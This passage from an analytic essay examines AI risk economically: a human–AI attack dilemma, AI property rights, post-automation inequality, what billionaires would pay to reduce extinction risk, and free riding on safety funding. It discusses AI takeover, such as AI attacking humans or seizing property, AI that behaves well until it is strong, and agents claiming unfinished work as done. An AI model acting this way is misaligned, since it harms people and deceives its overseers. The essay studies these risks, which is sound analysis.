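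Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein reject two obvious remedies. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down isn't credible, because honoring it would cost humans money and they could repeal it later. A peace treaty fails too, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue.

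One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A company might give an AI some computing power for the AI's own projects in return for a new cancer treatment. Courts can enforce a bargain of this size, and both sides gain from it. Over many bargains, these gains could exceed what either side could seize by force.

Suppose, for illustration, that peace also brings each side trade worth 200 a year, and each discounts the future at 5% a year. The trade is then worth 200/0.05 = 4,000 today, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 7,000. That is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. But trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting.

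As in Thompson's model, humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might have something to sell for longer than most people expect, either because they remain better at some tasks or because AI systems have more valuable things to do. But their argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. They accept that a far stronger system might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them.

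In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares future property owners to pensioners. He says that Americans with six-figure incomes give roughly 20% of their income to old people, mostly strangers, because paying tax is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AI systems might support humans for the same reason. A commenter replies that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power. Pensioners also vote, and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old themselves.

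AI rights would require someone with a fortune in AI shares to give up part of it to protect the rest. AI systems are now the property of the companies that make them, and an AI that could keep its wages would be worth less to those companies. Assadi sees a benefit in this, because companies could recover their costs only by training AI systems that wanted to pay them back, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment. A wealthy reader who agrees with Salib and Goldstein should fund legal research and lobbying before AI systems become too strong to need a bargain. They should also keep funding technical safety research, since contracts wouldn't restrain the strongest systems.

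### If owners kept everything

Some forecasts go much further, with the rich gaining permanently from full automation. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the fact that machines have so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated more capital, each machine therefore earned less and wages rose, which limited inequality. In rich countries, capital has usually received between 20% and 40% of income.

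Once robots can do all the work, capital's share of income approaches 100%, as in Growiec and colleagues' model, and nothing narrows the gaps between fortunes. Without heavy taxes on capital, those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, eventually own nearly everything. Within that group, the people who save most and take well-judged risks end up richest.

Small differences in saving would matter a great deal. If two heirs start with equal fortunes and earn 30% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the income and the other 60%, their fortunes grow at 27% and 18% a year. After 50 years, the first is about 40 times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel also expect the best investments to remain open mainly to large private investors. New entrepreneurs would no longer displace old money, because machines that somebody already owned would do the entrepreneurs' work. Millidge instead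 expects newcomers to capture the growth.

Money might also buy results more easily than it does now. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and gave it much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. But a company could copy an AI that does brilliant research as many times as it could afford. Rich people would no longer need to find talented people, and people without money would lose talent as their main way of catching up.

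If this picture is right, owners of capital stand to gain a great deal, provided that property rights survive. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from the essay's assumptions but disputes the assumptions themselves. They require humans to remain the main holders of capital, make sensible decisions in a world of much smarter minds, and have their claims respected indefinitely, however large those claims become. He finds the assumption that property will be respected especially odd in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth, since he sees such taxes as a mild violation of property rights. If AI systems could own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. They might also confiscate human property while respecting each other's, as has often happened to rich but politically weak groups. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property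 law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson raises a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it strange that AI could become so capable and still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. It seems more realistic to him that humans would lose control. Even if they kept it, he expects that people's ideas about property would change considerably once everyone had plenty.

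These objections seem right if one reads the essay as a forecast. Trammell and Patel say they describe only what follows if AI replaces labour and growth comes from capital, and that they leave out many other effects of advanced AI. But a billionaire who buys AI shares because of the essay is relying on its assumptions being true.

Someone who accepts Trammell and Patel's forecast has an enormous future fortune to protect, but also a strong reason not to give money away. Trammell and Patel think a family that spends down its capital would find it nearly impossible to recover, and donating also reduces capital. A donor who gives away 1% before the transition ends up with a 1% smaller share of the future. If the chance that property survives is 50%, and the donor cares only about that share, the gift is worth making only if it raises the chance to more than about 50.5%. For someone with $1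 billion, a $10 million gift would have to raise the chance by about half a percentage point.

If Zvi and Ben Thompson are right, shares in AI companies don't protect their owner against misaligned AI, because they would lose their value in exactly the world the owner fears. Money is useful mainly before that happens, so the owner gives up less by donating some of it than it appears. But the same is true of spending it on anything else, so a selfish owner would donate only if they believed a donation could make misaligned AI less likely.

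## What avoiding the loss is worth to one wealthy person

A donor who believes that money can make misaligned AI less likely still has to decide how much to give. Self-interest justifies giving no more than the donor's willingness to pay, which is the most they would give up to lower the risk. Economists estimate willingness to pay for reducing ordinary dangers such as car crashes and unsafe jobs, and the same method partly works for AI.

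### The price of a small risk

Suppose that someone would pay at most $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by one basis point. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million for a change that saves, on average, one of them. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die, only a rate for buying small reductions in risk:

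$$\text{payment} \approx v\,\Delta,$$

where $v$ is the value a person places on their own life and $\Delta$ is the reduction in their probability of death. According to the economist Charles Jones, US policymakers value a life at around $10 million.

Rich people should have a higher $v$. Let $u(w)$ be the well-being that a person gets from being alive with wealth $w$, and count death as zero. If they face a probability $p$ of dying, their expected well-being is $(1-p)\,u(w)$. The payment that exactly cancels the benefit of a tiny reduction in $p$ is then at the rate

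$$v = \frac{u(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)},$$

where $u'(w)$ is the well-being from one more dollar. Wealth makes life more pleasant, which raises the top of the fraction, and makes another dollar matter less, which lowers the bottom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a 2007 paper by Robert Hall and Jones that applies this reasoning to whole countries. As they get richer, more consumption adds little while more years of life keep their value, so they spend a growing share of income on health.

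The formula also implies that someone who already faces a 20% risk should pay 25% more for each basis point of risk reduction than someone who faces almost no risk, because the money they keep is less likely to be useful to them.

For a rough idea of the amounts, assume that $v$ rises in proportion to income. A value of $10 million is about 116 times US GDP per head. If a fortune yields 4% a year, the same multiple gives:

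| | Annual income | Value placed on own life | Worth of one basis point | Worth of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | $86,000 | $10 million | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Owner of $1 billion | $40 million | $4.65 billion | $465,000 | $46.5 million |
| Owner of $100 billion | $4 billion | $465 billion | $46.5 million | $4.65 billion |

The value a wealthy person places on their own life exceeds their whole fortune. That valuation works for small risks but not for large ones, because nobody can pay more than they have. For large risks, suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this log utility). A person who consumes $C$ times bare subsistence would then permanently give up at most a share $1 - C^{-p}$ of their consumption to remove a risk $p$ of immediate death. For a 10% risk, the share is 37% at 100 times subsistence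 and 60% at 10,000 times.

These amounts cover only the risk of death. If misaligned AI took a $1 billion fortune but left its owner alive, reducing that risk by one basis point would save the owner an expected $100,000. A cautious owner would pay somewhat more. So if AI takeover is likely to be lethal, fear of death probably accounts for most of what a billionaire would pay.

The weak point is the assumption about why rich people want money. If they want it for consumption, another dollar is worth almost nothing to them and they should pay a great deal for safety. This seems true of Yampolskiy's acquaintances who can't say what they would do with another billion. But someone who wants to be richer than other billionaires, or to control a company, may value the next billion nearly as much as the last one, and would pay less than the table suggests.

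### What whole societies should pay

Most published estimates are for whole societies. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how effective the spending is. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

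Jones's full model allows for uncertainty about whether spending would reduce the risk. In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement reports that if spending can cut the risk by only 20% instead of half, the best amount is 5.9% of GDP a year, or 29.5% if people also value the lives of later generations. The risk is broader than misaligned AI. Stanford GSB explains that Jones also worries about people using AI to make something like a lethal virus.

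Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get higher figures. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses for all of humanity between risky AI and perfectly safe AI that costs a fixed share of consumption every year forever. With log utility, 30% annual growth after AI takes over and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would still give up at least 10% if the chance of immediate extinction were 1%, with a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years.

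Growiec and Prettner link this last result to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the least worried experts, but it doesn't really follow from his view. They list his estimate of the overall risk as below 0.01%. Their 1% figures apply only after AI has taken over, which someone like LeCun considers very unlikely in the first place. For an immediate extinction risk $p$, their model with log utility reduces to

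$$\text{share of consumption} = 1 - e^{-p\,(\ln C_0 + g/\rho)},$$

where $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, $g$ is the growth rate and $\rho$ is the discount rate. With their numbers, a risk of 0.01% gives a payment of about 0.2% of consumption, which is still large next to current AI safety spending but nowhere near 10%.

Their published values also imply that $C_0$ is about 47,000, so that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. This is hard to believe. Setting $C_0$ at 100 lowers the payment for removing a 10% risk only from 87.5% to 77%. But they also find that a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, and setting $C_0$ at 100 raises that limit to about 6%.

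In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take up the cost-benefit case that Shulman made on the 80,000 Hours podcast and explain why democratic governments can't base it on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. That argument would require governments to reduce the risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

These spending levels are all based on gains to a whole population. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, which is more than almost anyone owns. A billionaire gets only one person's share of the benefit, although the table above suggests this share could be worth hundreds of times the average. The planner also has no particular age or state of health, and these can matter more to a selfish person than their wealth.

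### Why self-interest can favour speed

So far we have compared catastrophe with an ordinary life. But if AI goes well, it might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill the donor, and a selfish person has to count that benefit too.

In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. A person with log utility would accept up to a 33% chance. With somewhat more risk aversion, the limit drops to 2% or less, because someone who already lives well gains little from extra consumption. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises again to about 25%, even for very cautious people, because they care about their total risk of death, whether from AI or from other causes such as cancer.

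The same reasoning that makes rich people willing to pay a lot for safety also makes them willing to risk a lot for longer lives.

Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. Growiec and Prettner have a similar worry about the political leaders and chief executives who will probably decide whether to deploy such AI, since their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take this kind of gamble. In one case in Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with log utility accepts a 45% chance of immediate extinction, while the more cautious planner accepts 0.28%.

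Bostrom gives the most developed version of the argument from longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

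A smaller benefit makes the role of age easier to see. Suppose that aligned AI would add $G$ years to the life of someone who now has $L$ years left, and that this person cares only about their expected number of years. They should accept a risk $x$ of immediate death when

$$(1-x)(L+G) > L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x < \frac{G}{L+G}.$$

If AI would add 40 years of life, a person with 10 years left accepts a risk of up to 40/50, or 80%, and a person with 45 years left accepts up to 40/85, or about 47%. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, the limits are 99% and 97%, so age hardly matters.

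Bostrom also considers the case where life after AI is better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the person with 45 years left would accept a risk of 74% instead of 47%. A billionaire has less room for such improvement than a poor person of the same age. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Billionaires are comfortable, but many are also old, so his conclusion doesn't settle what they should want as a group.

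Few people would accept an 80% chance of immediate death for a chance at 40 more years. Bostrom says few would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models give each additional year less value as a life gets longer. The limits in the example are therefore too high for most people, but someone with little time left still has more reason to gamble.

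### When waiting makes AI safer

A choice between now and never also leaves out the option most relevant to a donor, which is to launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe falls at a constant rate $r$ for each year of delay. Let $m_0$ be a person's yearly risk of death before AI and $m_1$ the lower risk after a successful launch. In Bostrom's model, this person does best to wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

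$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

Until then, another year of research saves more expected life than the person loses by risking death from something else while waiting. For the two people in the age example, $m_0$ is 1/10 and 1/45, and $m_1$ is 1/50 and 1/85, which gives:

| | 10 years left | 45 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk, now or never | 80% | 47% |
| Risk at which to stop waiting, if it falls 10% a year | 39% | 8% |
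| Risk at which to stop waiting, if it falls 20% a year | 25% | 4% |
| Best delay from a 50% risk that falls 10% a year | 2.4 years | 17 years |
| Best delay from a 50% risk that falls 20% a year | 3.2 years | 11 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, a ten-year pause leaves the older person with about 3.5 fewer expected years than launching now, and the younger one with about 23 more. But both benefit from faster safety research. If the risk falls 20% a year instead of 10%, and each can choose the best launch date, the older person gains about 4 expected years and the younger one about 6. An old billionaire could therefore have a selfish reason to fund technical safety research and also to lobby against a pause.

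A single safety breakthrough might bring the launch forward without reducing the risk at launch. Because $p^*$ doesn't depend on the starting risk, a discovery that immediately cut the risk from 80% to 50% would lead the older person to launch after 2.4 years instead of 6.8, at the same 39% risk. Binder (2021) similarly concludes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to everyone. This problem arises only for people who can influence the launch date, which most donors can't.

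In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the average person has 40 years left to live and 1,400 to gain, and the delays worth accepting are mostly short. A 50% risk that falls 10% a year justifies waiting 9.4 years, but a 20% risk justifies only about eight months. If the risk falls very slowly, an early launch is also better, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he leans towards developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He leaves out future generations and says the calculation doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

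In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65 without dying in an AI apocalypse. Someone with his fears would want a much lower risk before launch, and the formula gives the same result if that person has decades left to live and research is making progress.

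### Impatience, heirs and disbelief

Impatience can lead someone either to delay launching AI or to launch it at once. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls only 1% a year, someone who counts all future years equally launches at once, because centuries of additional life are at stake. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year cares much less about those centuries and waits 29 years. But if life after AI would also be twice as good, the impatient person launches at once to enjoy it sooner.

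Concern for heirs usually makes old people more cautious. Suppose the person with 10 years left has a grandchild with 70 years left, who would also gain 40 years, and cares about the grandchild's life as much as their own. Together they have 80 years without AI and 160 if it goes well, so the highest acceptable risk in a choice between now and never falls from 80% to 50%. Bostrom points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, which might make them favour speed, so the two effects could roughly cancel across a population. They needn't cancel for a 75-year-old billionaire whose closest relatives are all younger. Caring about heirs isn't quite selfish, but it is much less demanding than altruism towards strangers, and it gives an old donor a reason to care about risks beyond their own lifetime.

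Disbelief in the risk has a larger effect than any of these. Suppose a project would remove one hundredth of whatever risk exists. For the owner of $1 billion in the first table, the project is worth about $9.3 million if they think the risk is 20%, but only about $4,650 if they think it is 0.01%. Someone with $100 billion who also thinks the risk is 0.01% would pay about $465,000, far less than the $9.3 million the owner of $1 billion would pay if they thought it was 20%.

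Some very wealthy people claim to believe in the danger. Growiec and Prettner report that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10–25% in interviews while continuing to build more powerful AI. All three run AI companies, so they aren't a fair sample of billionaires, and they may not be willing to bet money on numbers they gave offhand. If they mean what they say, though, even a small reduction in the risk should be worth millions of dollars to each of them, given the value they place on their own lives.

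## Why each wealthy person can leave the cost to others

A billionaire can value a reduction in AI risk at millions of dollars and still be better off not funding it, because they would pay the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone else.

Suppose that a $1 billion programme would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one basis point, and that a rich person values their own survival at $10 billion. The programme is worth $1 million to this person, who would lose a net $999 million by paying for it alone. Suppose also that 3,000 rich people together value their survival at $16 trillion. The programme is worth $1.6 billion to them, so they should pay for it as a group. But no member should pay the whole bill unless they value their own survival at more than $10 trillion.

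These totals are close to real ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Forbes had counted 3,028 billionaires worth a combined $16.1 trillion, so the example in effect assumes that they value survival at exactly the size of their fortunes. Bernama's *Global billionaire wealth tops US$20 trillion as Forbes list hits record 3,428* (2026) put the total a year later at $20.1 trillion among 3,428 billionaires, which raises the group's gain to about $2 billion. Still, no billionaire would gain enough to justify paying for the programme alone. Elon Musk, the richest, has $839 billion according to Outlook Business' *From Elon Musk to Mukesh Ambani* (2026), and would gain about $84 million from the billion-dollar programme.

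### Olson's theory of groups

Mancur Olson, the economist whose idea about rulers Henry Thompson borrowed, explained the general problem in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. In its opening chapter, *A Theory of Groups and Organizations*, he argued that members of a group share an interest in getting a benefit but not in paying for it, since each would prefer the others to pay. Enjoying a public good while leaving the cost to others is called free riding. Olson was responding to the many social scientists who had assumed that a group with a common interest would act on it.

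The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the older view, which treats a group's interest as if it were each member's, as a fallacy of composition. Anyone who argues that the rich will pay for AI safety because they stand to lose everything makes the same mistake. Olson himself applied his theory to the rich. In his entry on *collective action* for The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), he notes that a government that serves the capitalist class benefits every capitalist, including those who did nothing to bring it about.

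Let $V_g$ be the value of a public good to the whole group, $F_i$ the fraction of that value that goes to member $i$, and $C$ the cost. Member $i$ gains by paying for everything alone when

$$F_i V_g > C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad F_i > \frac{C}{V_g}.$$

In the example, $C/V_g$ is 1/1.6, so one person would need more than 62.5% of the group's combined stake in survival.

Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member passes this test. If a basis point cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, a stake of $100 billion would be enough, and Outlook Business counts 20 people with fortunes larger than that. In an *intermediate* group nobody passes, but there are few enough members to notice whether the others pay, and they may or may not reach a deal. In a *latent* group nobody would notice whether another member paid, so Olson expects no contributions without coercion or some separate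 reward. Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* says that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", though the label leaves out his exception for small groups.

A privileged group still tends to buy too little. Suppose that the first basis point costs $10 million, the second $20 million, the third $30 million and so on, and that everyone's stake equals their fortune. Musk gains $84 million from each one, so he buys eight. Scripps News' *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires list is here, some rankings may surprise you* (2026) lists Google co-founder Larry Page's fortune as $257 billion. Page would have bought two if nobody else had paid, but he buys none because the next one now costs $90 million. Together, all the billionaires would gain from buying about 200. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the member with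 the most at stake pays and the rest benefit without paying.

The group may also buy nothing at all. Olson admits in a footnote that every member of a privileged group might hold back in the belief that someone else will pay. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that $n$ people each gain $V$ from something that any one of them can buy for $C$, and that they decide separately. If each holds back with probability $q$, paying and holding back are equally attractive when

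$$V - C = V\,(1-q^{\,n-1}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q^{\,n-1} = \frac{C}{V},$$

and the chance that nobody pays is $(C/V)^{n/(n-1)}$. If a basis point costs $10 million and 20 people would each gain $20 million from it, that chance is about 48%. With only two such people it is 25%, so adding more rich people who care makes things worse. Olson doubts that a group would go on making this mistake permanently. With AI, though, making it for a few years could be enough if the money is useful only before a particular system exists.

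People free ride less than the theory predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone may have changed their incentives, that they may have motives besides self-interest, or that they may misunderstand the logic. Only changed incentives do much to support the self-interest argument. Unselfish donors don't need a self-interested reason to give, and people who employ financial advisers seem unlikely to misunderstand the logic.

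### What a basis point costs

Whether any billionaire should pay alone depends on the price of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), which nobody knows with any confidence. The best-known discussion began with the researcher Linch Zhang's Effective Altruism Forum post *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?* (2021). He was comfortable paying about $100 million for a basis point, leaned towards paying $300 million if the project was urgent, and was weakly against paying $1 billion.

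These are limits on what a philanthropic fund should pay, but the replies mix them with estimates of what safety costs. One commenter guessed that $50 million, well directed, could reduce existential risk by a basis point through alignment research, AI governance and movement-building. The commenter lowered the figure to $25 million after considering whether they would give up that much funding for a basis point. Another imagined that the effective altruism movement lost $2 billion of an assumed $50 billion, guessed that existential risk would rise from 10% to 10.13%, and calculated $154 million per basis point.

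One reply valued all present and future lives and got between $70 billion and $100 trillion, depending mainly on the discount rate. Its author considered these upper limits because a basis point would probably cost much less. In an interview, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave a figure of $20 billion, based on research on faster responses to new diseases. A commenter pointed out that she meant it as a conservative estimate and thought AI work was more cost-effective. A later review, *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, found that the answers clustered around $1 billion.

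So far the example has valued survival at the size of a person's fortune. The income-based method puts it at about 4.65 times the fortune, which gives:

| Price of one basis point | Origin of the price | Stake a sole payer needs | Fortune a sole payer needs | People that rich in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Assumption | $100 billion | $22 billion | More than 20 |
| $50 million | Commenter's first guess | $500 billion | $108 billion | At most 20 |
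| $100 million | Zhang's comfortable limit | $1 trillion | $215 billion | 5 |
| $154 million | Imagined loss of funds | $1.54 trillion | $331 billion | 1 |
| $1 billion | Cluster of answers | $10 trillion | $2.15 trillion | None |
| $20 billion | Cotra's interview | $200 trillion | $43 trillion | None |

At a cost of $100 million, Musk, Page, Sergey Brin, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg could each gain by paying alone, provided they believed the estimate. At $1 billion, nobody could gain by paying alone, but the eight richest people in the world would together gain about $1.07 billion, a surplus of only about 7%. Each would still prefer to let the other seven pay, though a deal among eight people seems far easier than one among 3,428. Seven of the eight also have fortunes tied to companies that build AI or supply computing power for it, so their interests differ from those of a typical rich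 person. At $20 billion, even all the billionaires together would not gain by paying.

I wouldn't put much weight on any single row. The forum answers date from 2021 and 2022 and cover existential risks of every kind, including disasters that people would survive but that would destroy most of the future's potential. Zhang later called his numbers "very not robust" and thought the true price was probably higher. In *.01% Fund* (2022), he said he had no model of how effective any existing project was, and that people working on AI mostly couldn't tell whether they were raising or lowering the risk. A donor who can't tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk has no price to compare with their stake.

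*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the effect of adding people to the field instead of money. In one of its models, an additional career in AI safety lowers existential risk by 49 in a million, or about half a basis point. Assuming a career costs $10 million in salary and support, lowering the risk by one basis point costs about $20 million. The post describes its models as "extremely naive", assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%, and warns that the result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field.

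### Agreeing to pay together

The rich could sign a pledge that binds them only if enough others sign. In the original example, the 3,000 people could split the $1 billion in proportion to their stakes. Someone with a $10 billion stake would pay $625,000 and gain $1 million, and the ratio of gain to payment would be the same for everyone else.

Olson explains why such pledges tend to fail. If everyone has to sign, any one person can hold out for a bribe, and so can all the others. If some people can stay out, each hopes that the rest will reach the target without them. Suppose that the person with the $10 billion stake sees a probability $a$ that the pledge succeeds only if they sign and a probability $b$ that it succeeds anyway. Signing gains them $375,000 in the first case and costs them $625,000 in the second, so they should sign only if

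$$a > \tfrac{5}{3}\,b.$$

These pledges suit the very richest best, because one signature could often be decisive among eight potential signatories but hardly ever among 3,000. Setting the shares is also difficult, because if people pay according to how much they fear AI, each has a reason to understate that fear. No group of billionaires appears to have made a public pledge of this kind for AI safety in 2025 or 2026.

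Matching increases the safety each donated dollar buys. Without a match, a dollar spent on the $1 billion programme buys the person with the $10 billion stake a tenth of a cent's worth of safety. A one-to-one match raises this to a fifth of a cent. For that person to break even, someone would have to add $999 to every dollar. For Musk, with a stake equal to his fortune, they would have to add about $11.

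Some funders do offer small matches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match one to one the first $1.6 million raised in the 2025 fundraiser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Nate Soares is president. This might persuade someone who already wanted to give, but it would do almost nothing to persuade a selfish donor. Whoever provides the matching money must also have overcome the same temptation to free ride, and the match adds nothing if they would have given that money anyway.

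A pooled fund spares donors the work of finding and checking projects. Olson counts such organising costs as a separate hurdle, since a group has to organise before it gets any of the benefit. A well-run fund could also find cheaper ways to improve safety. If it cut the price of a basis point from $1 billion to $100 million, the number of potential sole payers in the table would rise from none to five. Otherwise, a fund doesn't change the incentive, because someone who wouldn't gain from giving $1 million directly wouldn't gain from giving it through a fund.

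Zhang's proposed fund would have made early grants of $30,000 to $10 million to projects that might eventually reduce risk by a basis point for between $100 million and $1 billion. He meant it mainly for risks better understood than AI, and by September 2022 he had no real plans to launch it. A government organised a more recent pool, as Olson might have expected. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million, in July 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

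### Rewarding those who pay

Large groups that do act together usually have what Olson calls *selective incentives*, which reward people who pay or punish people who don't. Trade unions can make membership a condition of getting a job, and professional associations offer their members insurance and referrals. Rich people can reward one another with approval, which costs less to provide.

The person who contributes $625,000 to the $1 billion programme gets about $625 worth of extra safety from that contribution. Esteem, invitations or avoided embarrassment among friends and rivals would have to be worth the other $624,375. For someone with a $10 billion fortune, that is like $6 to someone with $100,000. So social pressure could plausibly make up the difference for a modest contribution, though not for a gift of $1 billion.

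The desire for social approval can motivate giving only if other people can see who gave and care about the gift. Investors who think the danger is nonsense may make a donor feel foolish. Someone who gives to impress their friends would be just as happy giving to an opera house, so fear of AI adds little to this motive unless the friends share that fear.

Catastrophe insurance would give a company a financial reason to pay for prevention. The insurer would sell policies that pay out after an AI disaster, keep part of the premiums in assets likely to survive one, and spend the rest on AI safety to make a payout less likely. If it had sold $10 trillion of cover and could honour it, cutting the risk by one basis point would save it an expected $1 billion. It would therefore just break even on the programme that no billionaire should fund alone.

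But an insurer can't lose more than it owns. If it has $100 billion of capital, cutting the chance of a larger disaster by one basis point would be worth only about $10 million to its shareholders. Rival insurers would also benefit from its safety spending, and could charge less because they hadn't paid for it. Nobody could collect on a policy after extinction, so a selfish person has no reason to insure against it. The scheme can therefore raise money only from fear of disasters that leave the policyholder or their heirs alive and the courts working.

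The insurance now on sale covers much less. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, offers businesses insurance against failures of AI agents and audits those agents against a safety standard. This gives its customers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but the same precautions may or may not help against an AI system that is trying to take over.

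### Getting taxpayers to pay

Taxation removes free riding among the people who pay the tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone voting on a compulsory payment chooses between everyone paying and nobody paying, so they can't choose to be the only one who benefits without paying. A large country may also pass Olson's test by itself, even though other countries would ride free. At the price Carl Shulman used for an American life, a basis point is worth about $130 billion to the United States, which is more than any price in the table.

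A selfish billionaire may therefore do best to spend money on persuading governments to spend more. Suppose a campaign could persuade the United States to spend 1% of GDP, about $290 billion, on AI safety for one year, a level of spending that Jones thinks can be justified in most of his scenarios. If each basis point cost $1 billion, the programme would buy 290 basis points, worth $290 million to the person with the $10 billion stake. A 1% tax on income would cost this person about $4 million if their fortune earned 4% a year. They would then gain by paying for a $10 million campaign, even alone, if it raised the chance of success by at least 3.5 percentage points.

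Assuming a constant price is generous, since the cheapest projects would run out long before spending reached $290 billion. If the money bought only 29 basis points, the campaign would have to raise the chance by 40 percentage points. A donor who wanted only the original $1 billion programme would gain at most $1 million from it, so a $10 million campaign would never be worthwhile. Lobbying helps most when a small campaign seeks a very large programme, a combination that politicians have some reason to distrust.

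Lobbying is also a public good for everyone who wants the law, so a billionaire can leave that to others as well. But lobbying costs much less, so it is more likely that one person would gain enough from the law to cover the whole cost. A politician who expects to win votes by taking up the cause may also do some of the work for free.

Larger groups can also campaign more effectively. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray model groups that lobby against each other and find that Olson's pessimism about large groups is often wrong. If doubling a member's effort at least quadruples the burden on that member, larger groups are more effective even when the prize is entirely private. If the burden rises more gently, larger groups can still be more effective when enough of the prize is public, and survival is almost entirely public.

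This favours a campaign in which many people each write letters, attend meetings and use up a little goodwill with officials. It applies less to donations, because giving a second million is hardly more of a burden to a billionaire than giving the first. The campaign would probably also face lobbying from AI companies, whose owners are fewer than the campaigners and would keep much of what they gained.

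## What the owners of AI companies have reason to pay for

The owners of AI companies already pay for some safety work because it helps them sell. A business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent leaks customers' data or claims to have finished work it never did. Buyers pay more for a product without these faults. Other safety work lowers a risk that everyone shares, including people who never buy the product, and a company can't charge those people for it.

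Suppose that a company worth $E$ spends $c$ on safety. The spending brings in $R$ from customers and lowers by $\Delta$ the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company. Shareholders who care only about money gain when

$$R + \Delta E > c.$$

For a company valued at $1 trillion, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $100 million. If that reduction costs $1 billion, the work must also bring in more than $900 million from customers to be profitable. At the price Carl Shulman used for American lives, the same reduction is worth about $130 billion to the United States, but the company collects almost none of that.

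### Safety that a buyer can see

Some work improves both sales and safety. An agent that stays within the permissions its user gave it is easier to sell and less likely to break into another company's systems. Profit may therefore be enough reason for companies to fix alignment faults that customers notice, since unreliable agents are hard to sell for office work. But a customer can't easily tell an honest system from one that behaves well only until it is strong enough to do something else, so research on telling them apart may earn little extra revenue.

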